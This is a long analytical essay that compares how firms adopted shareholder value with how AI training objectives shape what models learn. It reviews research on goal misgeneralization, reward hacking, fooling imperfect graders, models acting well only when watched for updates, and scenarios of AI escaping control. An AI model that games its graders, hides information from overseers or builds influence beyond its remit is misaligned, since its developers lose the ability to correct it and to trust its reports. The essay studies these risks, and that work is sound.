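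Managers therefore copy what seems to have worked for others, such as a conventional mark-up or a "proper" level of advertising. Copying also protects them, since people more readily forgive a mistake that everyone else was making. Executives who bought unrelated businesses in the 1960s and sold them in the 1980s may have been following convention both times.

If vagueness is the problem, greater pressure should lead to more gaming, because managers will look for something definite to aim at, such as earnings per share. Alchian warned against confusing a rule of business with the aim behind it, which he compared to controlling a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle by hand. An executive who puts off maintenance to meet a forecast does something similar.

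### People with goals of their own

Cyert and March described the company as a coalition whose members want different things before anyone gives the company a goal. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) treats it as a basic fact about organisations that the firm receives the profits and losses. A bank clerk receives a wage, and the bank's profit affects her only through what her managers, who have their own aims, decide to reward or punish.

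This explanation differs from the one about managers' power, because taking away people's power to refuse a goal doesn't make them want what the owners want. Staff at Wells Fargo, for example, had almost no power to resist the sales goals, and thousands of them responded by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

More pressure should therefore bring more gaming, and more concealment in any part of the job that nobody checks. Owners can partly avoid this by hiring people who already share their goal. Wages fell after companies appointed business graduates, which suggests that this works to some extent. But if owners hire someone to supervise the company, that person also has her own goals, as investors in private equity found when they paid fees that didn't depend on results.

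### Does the market remove firms that don't maximise?

None of this explains why better-run competitors don't drive wasteful companies out of business. Friedman argued in 1953 that they do. In his view, firms that happened to act as a profit maximiser would prosper and expand, and the others would lose resources, whether their managers calculated carefully, followed habit or acted at random. Economists could therefore assume that firms act as if they maximise profit.

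*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls this the extreme form of an argument Alchian had made more mildly. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of the roads. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving. The market can select suitable firms in the same way, whatever their managers intend.

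But Alchian held that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the largest profits it could make. He wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If a washing machine sells for $400, a company that makes one for $380 will survive and a company that spends $420 won't. The survivor may never learn that it could have made the machine for $300.

Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example in which a million pairs of people toss coins against each other once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

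Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* recounts two further objections that the economist Sidney Winter made in 1964. First, if firms acted at random, the market would have nothing to select, because a firm's success this year would not predict its behaviour next year. Selection has to work on something that lasts, such as the rule a firm uses to set its prices. Second, firms with different rules can take the same action. Three bakeries might all charge $5 for a loaf that costs them $4, one because it has calculated the best price, one because it always adds 25 percent, and one because it copies its neighbour. While costs stay the same, the market can't select among their rules. If the cost rises to $6, the second bakery will charge $7.50 whether or not that is the best price.

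Economists have since built formal models of selection, but Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, concludes that these models need strong assumptions to show that firms must maximise profit or fail. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe one such model, in which prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. Profit maximisers then have the most to reinvest and eventually dominate. But if prices respond to what firms do, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, adds that where firms have market power, a firm may outlast its rivals by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

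Firms that maximise profit can even be the least likely to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved this for companies that want to pay their investors as much as possible over time. In a simplified case, a company has a 90 percent chance each year of earning $5 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million. Its managers pay out everything above $10 million of capital, because extra capital would earn too little to be worth keeping. Two bad years in a row will bankrupt the company, which is certain to happen eventually and takes 110 years on average.

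A second company has the same prospects but pays out only $2 million a year, half its average earnings. Its reserves tend to grow, so it has some chance of lasting forever. On this model, the managers whom Jensen criticised for holding on to cash are the ones whose companies are most likely to survive. The first company's shareholders may not mind if it fails, since they have already received their money. The model also leaves out takeovers, which might remove the cautious managers.

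Evidence from factories suggests that selection is slow. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. He reported in a 2011 survey of the research that factories keep roughly 60 to 80 percent of their lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, a factory 30 percent behind the average would still be 2 to 10 percent behind after five years. Individual factories catch up, but others fall behind, so the gap within the industry remains.

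Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found a similar spread in the quality of management. In a 2007 study, they scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as how they tracked performance and promoted staff. Well-managed companies were more productive and more likely to survive, so selection has some effect. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed the company to its eldest son.

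A company can have these gaps without pursuing some other goal. Bloom and colleagues later gave free management advice to large Indian textile firms, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Families owned and ran these firms, so they had good reason to want the extra profit, but many didn't know about the better practices or doubted they would work.

If weak selection alone explained why firms took up the goal only in part, more pressure from shareholders would change nothing unless competition also became stronger. Even then, firms would only have to do better than their rivals.

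### What greater pressure would do

| Explanation | Prediction if pressure greatly increases | How well the corporate evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring costs more than it saves | Convergence on the goal, if monitoring gets cheaper or one owner pays for it | Well: companies changed most under a single owner |
| Managers can resist | Better concealment, then convergence once they lose their power | Well: companies left pay plans unused, but raiders broke up conglomerates |
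| The goal is too vague | More gaming of whatever people can measure | Well, for executives facing forecasts and staff with quotas |
| People have their own goals | More gaming and concealment, including by supervisors | Fairly well: false accounts at Wells Fargo, private equity fees |
| Market selection is too weak | No change, unless competition also increases | Badly: companies changed without it, though it helps explain why poorly run firms last |

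The evidence suggests that the top managers of large companies converged on the goal, while people whose pay or reputation depended on a narrow measure were more likely to game it. The kind of pressure seems to matter as much as the amount. Larger rewards without better monitoring tended to produce gaming. Private equity firms combined large rewards with close monitoring and control of the board, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference.

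A firm that successfully hides its departures from shareholder value can also look as if it has adopted the goal. In the 1990s, for example, backdated stock options would have looked like ordinary incentives. Some of the apparent success of shareholder pressure may therefore be concealment.

Anyone who applies the corporate record to other cases, from armies to AI systems, needs to know which of these limits still apply. The cost of monitoring and the power of managers limit how hard owners can press. These limits may disappear for someone who can watch every action cheaply, or whose agents can't fight back. Harsher punishment alone may not be enough to end disloyalty. Morck notes that armies and governments can punish it far more severely than companies can, but some remains because monitoring is costly.

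A vague goal and members with their own aims are structural limits. Stronger pressure can make their effects worse, as it does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when a teacher is paid for test scores.

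## How far is training an AI system like setting a goal for a firm?

Shareholders and AI developers both delegate work that they can't fully supervise, and both use a number to influence the results. The parts correspond roughly like this:

| In a company | In AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, acting through a board | The developer | A developer can rebuild the system or replace it |
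| Shareholder value, the stated goal | The behaviour the developer intends | Developers often have no full statement of what they intend |
| A performance measure, such as earnings per share | The reward | Training uses the reward to alter the system |
| The manager | The trained system | The manager had goals before she took the job |
| Audits and independent directors | Tests and monitoring | A developer can put the same system through the same situation thousands of times |

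Some writers compare an AI system to a manager, as this table does. Others compare it to a whole company, which is less exact because a company contains many people who want different things.

### Companies as slow AIs

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, described corporations as intelligent agents that already exist alongside people, and thought the risk of robots taking over was very small. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. Boing Boing (2017) noted that the writer Ted Chiang held the same view.

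Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually uses up the solar system's metal. He argued that Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises cargo in orbit, but that all companies share an underlying goal of raising revenue, because those that don't make money go bust or get bought. But the need to survive doesn't make companies maximise revenue. As Alchian argued in 1950, a company can survive on some profit even if it could have made much more. Revenue is also a poor substitute for shareholder value, because managers who want to run a bigger company can raise revenue through expansion that loses shareholders money.

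In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the publisher Tim O'Reilly took the idea from Stross and named shareholder value as the overriding command. He thinks executives fail to restrain their companies because share options reward them for pursuing the same goal. One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the warnings about its painkiller OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. He may be right about Purdue, but many companies followed the command only loosely, and options often paid executives for luck.

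The AI theorist Eziezer Yudkowsky objected to such comparisons in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a reference site with many pages on AI safety. He argued that a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010 by organising its staff, because it would have played little better than its best player. Companies outperform individuals on work that divides into many parts, such as designing an airliner, but they think no faster than their employees and can't redesign their employees' brains.

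Employees also have their own interests. If a company would gain from murdering a rival's chief executive, the employees who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit, so they have little reason to do it. Yudkowsky's objections are strong against using companies to predict how dangerous a superintelligence would be. They matter less to the question of whether a firm or an AI system adopts a goal imposed on it, though the point about employees suggests that an AI system may be able to pursue such a goal more single-mindedly than a company does.

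### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Comparing the system to one agent is more precise, because economists have a theory of contracts between principals and agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, started from the ideal contract, which would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people don't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Designers of rewards face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

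Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. She walks around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention it, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that law and custom have added an implied term to the contract. A robot rewarded for each box has no such term and will knock over the vase. A rule against disturbing anything wouldn't solve the problem, because if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody will mind a broken vase. They conclude that AI systems need some way to consult human norms outside the reward. Systems that have since been trained on large amounts of human writing can often work out such unstated terms, but they may not follow them.

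Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about teachers and test scores. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for letting other drivers merge. It may therefore be best to reward quick arrival less strongly than one could.

They also draw a suggestion from the theory of property rights, in which an owner sometimes does best by selling the firm to the agent. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, this might mean adding rewards for the network's size, advertising revenue and reputation. But one tag has almost no effect on advertising revenue, just as a bank clerk has almost no effect on the share price. The added quantities are also proxy measures, so they could go wrong too.

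A contract between two parties leaves out everyone else. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can go wrong in its objective, in what people know about it, and in whose interests it serves. Predictive policing can go wrong in all three ways. Past arrests are a biased measure of crime, outsiders can't easily see the bias, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of a system that keeps people on a social network, as its operator wants, but also makes politics more polarised. Jensen left such harms to governments, and Korinek and Balwit also think these harms call for governance, not just better engineering.

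Economists' models might also predict how badly AI agents will serve people. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described automated systems gradually escaping human control. Hanson thought this scenario didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. Economists in that field measure agency rents, which are what agents gain because principals can't see everything the agents know and do. In most models, these rents are modest.

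For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched that literature and consulted economists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out a catastrophic surprise. In Christiano's story, AI systems need only ordinary rents, because the worst harm comes later, when they use the influence they have accumulated.

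Hanson replied that people can criticise any theory for its assumptions, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show why. This is a reasonable demand, but we can't use models that exclude surprises to estimate how likely surprises are. The corporate record has a similar weakness, because shareholders and managers have roughly equal abilities.

### One number, or several in turn?

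Jensen wanted a company to have one objective throughout. Developers typically train a chatbot or AI agent in stages, each with a different objective.

In the first stage of training, the system reads a huge quantity of text and predicts it by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the one that came next, its loss is −ln p, and training adjusts the system to lower the average loss. The loss is 1.61 for a word it gave a 20 percent chance and 0.69 for a word it gave a 50 percent chance. The text comes from people with all kinds of aims, and the system improves by predicting what all of them wrote.

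In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. In the usual version, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 88 percent. The developer then trains the system to produce answers that score well. Another AI model, working from written principles, can replace some of the human judges.

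Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier system, so that an answer counts for

r − β ln(π / π₀),

where π₀ was the answer's probability before this stage, π is its probability now, and β is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.5. An answer that scores 3 but has become twenty times as likely counts for 1.5, while an answer that scores 2 and is as likely as before counts for 2. Here β does the same work as w in the pricing example, because it states how much of one thing the developer will give up for another.

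The third stage uses tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Developers may repeat or mix the stages. At any moment the training procedure has one number to improve, which meets Jensen's requirement of a single objective. Over the whole of training it has several, and usually nobody states how much predictive accuracy to give up for a given gain in human approval. The system resembles a manager who has worked for three bosses, each with a clear but different target.

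AI researchers also disagree about whether one number could be enough. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by learning to maximise a single reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must still recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. One number can also combine several aims, as Jensen's overall score did.

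Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that an agent should often receive several scores and keep them separate. Suppose a system learns to set prices for the company in the earlier example, where w, the value of a point of market share, is 2. If it learns only from the combined score, it learns to charge $8 and has to learn again when the board raises w to 6. A system that has learned the profit and market share at each price can switch to $6 immediately. Vamplew and colleagues also worry that a system that maximises one number without limit will damage whatever the number omits.

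Somebody must still choose w before the company can set a price, as Jensen would say, but people can make that choice after they have seen the alternatives, and can change it. Another difference is that Jensen needed a single number to judge managers and hold them to account, while Silver and colleagues wanted one to explain where abilities come from. Even if a squirrel owed all its skills to one reward, we could not infer from that whether a board should use one measure.

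A single number can fail for another reason. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions a day and must turn either left at both or right at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left or right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second. The designer needs L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ each to be larger than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. No choice of rewards can do this, because the two good totals add up to the same amount as the two bad ones.

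David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the present situation and action can capture the task. In the robot's case, the designer can fix this with a reward that also depends on what the robot did at the first junction.

### Pay and training work differently

A bonus motivates a manager because she already wants money. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the usual incentives rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A developer could build an agent that cares about its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentives are meant to correct.

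Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas agency law deals mostly with disloyalty. Lack of competence describes the failure of a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy, but it fits the boat-racing system less well, since that system was very good at earning points.

Korinek and Balwit think the difference between paying a worker and training an AI system is smaller than it looks. An economist takes the worker's goals as fixed and finds incentives that lead the worker to act as the employer wants, while an AI developer tries to give the system suitable goals directly. If goals determine actions, both methods can produce the same behaviour. They add that parents, officers and religions have always tried to change people's goals.

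Training an AI system differs from paying an employee in how long the effect lasts. A salesperson who offers discounts to earn commission will probably stop if the company abolishes commission, but a trained system normally keeps the behaviour that training produced, even without further rewards. Business education therefore resembles training more closely than pay does, since it seems to have changed how managers treated their workers even where share-based pay was low.

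The mechanics of reinforcement learning are also unlike a promise of payment. In one basic method, the system tries an action a, receives a reward R, and the training procedure changes the system's internal numbers θ by

Δθ = η × R × ∇ ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the system gave to that action, η sets the size of the step, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Suppose a system has two possible answers, equally likely at first, with a single number θ controlling the balance between them, and the first answer earns a reward of 1. With η at 1, giving that answer once raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent, and giving it again raises it to 71 percent.

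If a third answer would earn 100 but the system never tries it, the 100 has no effect. A manager, however, might change her plans as soon as she heard about a bonus a hundred times larger than her usual one.

Alex Turner drew a general conclusion from this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that we shouldn't expect a system to care about reward itself just because reward shaped it. In one example, a person presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because nothing has reinforced plans about it. Jensen drew a similar distinction between a scorecard and a motive, though he expected managers to know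 what their score was.

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Turner proposed that reinforcement produces several values, which they call shards, each active in particular circumstances. A baby who happens to drink juice enjoys the sugar, and this strengthens whatever led her to reach for the juice. At first that influence acts only when she can see juice. As she learns more, she may look for juice in the next room, but she now wants the juice, not the reward signal in her brain. A trained system with many shards might be helpful in conversation but careless with the truth when it writes code that a computer will grade. This resembles Cyert and March's company, where the sales department gets its way one month and the finance department the next. Shard theory is still largely a conjecture, drawn from informal reasoning about how brains and networks learn.

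Ajeya Cotra argued the same year, in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, that training powerful systems on human feedback could favour systems that aim for a good score. Suppose graders judge 95 tasks in 100 correctly and prefer a wrong but persuasive answer in the other five. A system that always does the task properly gets a good score on 95, while one that works out what the graders want to see can get a good score on all 100. Training will therefore tend to strengthen the second approach if the system ever tries it, and more training gives it more chances to try.

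Turner seems right that the mechanism doesn't by itself make a system want reward. But his robot had to stumble on plans about the button, whereas a system that has read about AI training can think about its graders without such an accident. Still, a system could also reach 100 by learning a separate trick for each of the five mistakes, without any general aim of scoring well, so the scores alone wouldn't show whether it had that aim.

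### Which limits remain

All five explanations for why companies only partly adopted shareholder value have some counterpart in AI training, but some carry over better than others. Monitoring costs carry over in part. A developer can record everything an AI agent does and can check at almost no cost whether a program passes its tests, but judging a business plan costs much more. Kolt notes that agents may act too fast for people to follow, and that AI systems used to monitor them could have the same faults.

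Early in training, an AI system has little of the power to resist that managers have, since it can't reject an update the way a board can reject a takeover bid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that more advanced systems might withhold information to keep their present reward. A system that understood its training might, in principle, do the same by behaving well whenever it expected an update.

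The closest parallel between firms and AI training is the vagueness of the goal, because both face the problem of the incomplete contract. The problem may be worse in training, since a bank clerk might find one or two dubious ways to meet her quota in a year, while a system can make millions of attempts at a task.

People who join a company bring their own goals. LaCroix holds that AI agents have no values of their own, only the objectives that people program into them. That is fair at the very beginning of training, but by the time human feedback starts, the system has already learned many habits from prediction, and later rewards act on those habits. The parts of a network can pass information directly to one another, without the meetings and reports that people in a company need. The training procedure can also calculate how each internal number affected an action, though in a long task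 it may still reinforce a step that didn't help. But AI agents can delegate part of their work to other agents, and a developer who allows this may face some of the problems of a company with several layers of management.

Weak selection is the part of the comparison that applies least to AI training. Markets remove whole companies, slowly, and often spare inefficient ones. Training makes many small corrections to a single system, so behaviour that scores slightly worse is much less likely to last. Training can still get stuck on a solution that isn't the best, like Alchian's grasshopper at the top of the wrong rock. It also has the weakness Winter found in markets, where three bakeries with different rules could all charge $5 a loaf. Two systems that have learned different goals may give the same answers and earn the same rewards throughout training, then act differently when circumstances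 change.

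## What do AI systems learn from a single training objective?

In simple games, AI systems trained on one objective have often learned a different goal that earned the same reward. AI systems have also kept goals from earlier training after further training. The evidence on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is harder to interpret because their mistakes on hard problems vary a great deal between attempts, but the preferences they state are fairly consistent.

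To find out what goal a system has learned, researchers put it in a situation where the possible goals would lead it to do different things. Economists likewise look for situations where the interests of managers and shareholders conflict, but they usually have to wait for one to occur. AI researchers can design the situation and repeat it hundreds of times.

### A goal that happened to fit

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to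 the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. An agent that fell into a pit would only have shown a lack of skill. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, but during training, an agent that simply went right would have earned the same rewards as one that sought coins. The case of the bank clerk who opened useless accounts is different, because her employer rewarded the wrong thing.

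The researchers estimated how often an agent that can't see the coin would run into it by chance. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. Further tests suggested that the agents had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall at the end of the level.

The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Neither choice was clearly wrong, since training had never shown whether colour or shape mattered.

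In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. They were like a manager who rose through a company while expansion was profitable and keeps expanding when it no longer is.

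A few exceptions during training can prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found the same failure, but also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

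The share of exceptions a system needs in training to learn the intended goal depends on the game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three maze games and varied the share of levels where pursuing a substitute goal would not achieve the intended one. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the substitute when these levels made up less than about 10 percent of the total in two of the games and less than about 1 percent in the third.

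Their explanation is that training seldom finds the very best behaviour and usually stops somewhere near it. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100, and the mouse earns 1 point for reaching it. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 99 points, while one that looks for the cheese earns 100. If training stops within 1 percent of the best possible score, it may produce either mouse. In general, a substitute goal can survive if

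α ≤ ε,

where α is the share of levels that separate the two goals and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates, as a fraction of the highest possible reward. Selection in training is stricter than selection in markets, but it can only penalise a wrong goal in situations that training includes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to correct this by choosing levels according to regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the score the mouse gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't. A training method that repeats the levels with the highest regret therefore shows this mouse many more of the exceptions. In the game with cheese in the corner, when only 1 percent of the levels were exceptions, every version of the method taught the mouse to look for the cheese.

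The strongest version, which used the true best score for each level, worked well in all three games even when exceptions were as rare as 1 in 100,000. But in the game with keys and chests, the method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best score from past results. An auditor looking for a company's worst decisions would also have to rely on an estimate, since nobody knows how much the company could have earned.

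### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers typically train a chatbot in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the last objective replaces the earlier ones, using agents that searched small mazes for an object of a particular shape and colour. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object to produce 96 more. An agent might first learn to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross.

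They then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects, often ones it had never seen in training, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. The agents generally had consistent preferences between these objects, although nothing in training had required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. They then converted the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one object over the other, using the same formula that reward models use for people's preferences.

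If object A scores 1 point more than object B, and B scores 1 point more than object C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 percent of the other pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

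After the second stage, the agent still placed some value on the first object's features, even when the second object didn't share them. So an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross would tend to stay somewhat attracted to diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. This is probably because an agent that already goes towards red things can get much of the reward for finding a red cross without learning to recognise crosses. The order of training could therefore change which objects the agent preferred.

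Similarly, chief executives who took their MBAs before business schools adopted agency theory were more inclined to buy unrelated businesses. But Brown and Young's agents were small networks in very simple mazes, and nothing suggests that they protected their earlier goals on purpose. The second stage of training rewarded them for reaching a new object but didn't penalise them for being drawn to the old one.

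Large language models also keep much of what they learn first, though it may be wrong to call this a goal. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that when such models were fine-tuned again, the behaviour that developers had added deteriorated quickly at first, and the models moved back towards what they had learned from the original text. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text.

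Ji and colleagues explain this with an argument from data compression. The original text is far larger than the set of later examples, so further training disturbs the effects of the later examples much more easily. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the surprising consequence that more deeply aligned models can revert faster, because they have moved further from where they started.

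A model can "resist" in this sense without wanting anything. People with many different aims wrote the text it was first trained on, so a model that goes back to imitating that text has not returned to a single older goal. The managers who raised wages once laws protected them from takeovers are not a close parallel, because they had less to fear, whereas these models changed because someone trained them again.

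### Learning how the test works

A system can also learn a feature of the test instead of the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Suppose a model can work out the right answer to 80 percent of such questions when each has four options. If it learns to choose A every time, its score rises to 100 percent, but it will score only about 25 percent once the options are shuffled.

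The models learned to choose answers by position. Their written reasoning also diverged from the answers they selected, so readers could no longer rely on it to explain the choice. The change appeared on kinds of questions outside the training, and further training on unbiased questions reversed it only unevenly.

This resembles a teacher drilling pupils for a test more closely than the CoinRun result does, because the position of an answer is a feature of the test, not of the subject. But the researchers introduced the flaw deliberately, so their experiment shows that a model will exploit such a flaw and what can happen as a result, not how often ordinary training contains one.

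Researchers have also found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice and reward hacking among the kinds of examples that have had this effect.

A developer who mistakenly rewards cheating on one task may get a system that behaves worse elsewhere. This risk is hard to estimate from experiments in which researchers choose the bad examples themselves. Economists' models of gaming do not include it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying a teacher for test scores changes how she divides her effort but not her tastes.

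### Do the mistakes point to a goal?

The CoinRun agents tended to fail in the same way, by running to the end of the level. Language models often fail differently each time they attempt the same problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used how much a model's failures vary to ask whether it fails because it pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no consistent goal. Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or took part in its fellowship programme.

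They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose four systems each make four attempts to find a company's best price, which is $8. Each system's error is the average of the squared distances between its answers and $8.

| System | Its four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
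|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $6, $6, $6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| B | $6, $10, $6, $10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| C | $6, $8, $6, $8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| D | $7.90, $8.10, $7.90, $8.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

System A might be trying to win market share at the expense of profit. System B's errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence".

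The researchers tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on programming tasks and on science and safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula to each kind of task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

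The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but more of their error came from variance. This suggests that the earlier result doesn't only reflect models guessing more on harder problems, which take longer.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which they took as a sign that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

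Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. The average of system B's four answers is $8, while the average of system A's is still $6. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like models pursuing a goal nobody trained them for. The choice of objective is still just as important. They believed that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worried that a badly chosen objective will come to cause most of the error as models become more capable. A model that reliably pursued the wrong measure would have high bias and low variance.

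*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objected that variance as a share of error doesn't measure whether a system lacks a goal. By that measure, System D is completely incoherent, although it is much better than the others at finding the right price. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing in every situation. The critique also argued that small models in the last experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim.

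A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random. Someone who always played rock in rock, paper, scissors would be consistent and easy to beat. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only how consistent errors were across attempts. The researcher also conceded that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

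Another commenter defended the measure by arguing that a capable system with one wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, as the CoinRun agents did. Variable errors therefore seem to be some evidence against such a goal, at least on the tasks tested, but they don't show that the system has no goals. The washing machine company in Cyert and March's theory changed its price from month to month because its departments had different targets. An outsider who knew only the best price and the prices the company charged might have thought the changes were random. If a system has several values that are active in different circumstances, as shard theory proposes, its errors could look random too.

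Hägele and colleagues also report a 2023 survey by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent ones were generally ranked as less coherent. A large company might well seem less coherent than a small one. A commenter on the critique observed that Google is much more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but arguably less unified.

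However, the survey is weak evidence about goals. The people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, perhaps because the question combined pursuing a single goal with avoiding self-defeating behaviour. A company could pursue a dozen aims and be good at all of them. Outsiders may also find a clever organisation's plans harder to understand and mistake them for confusion.

### Do the stated preferences guide behaviour?

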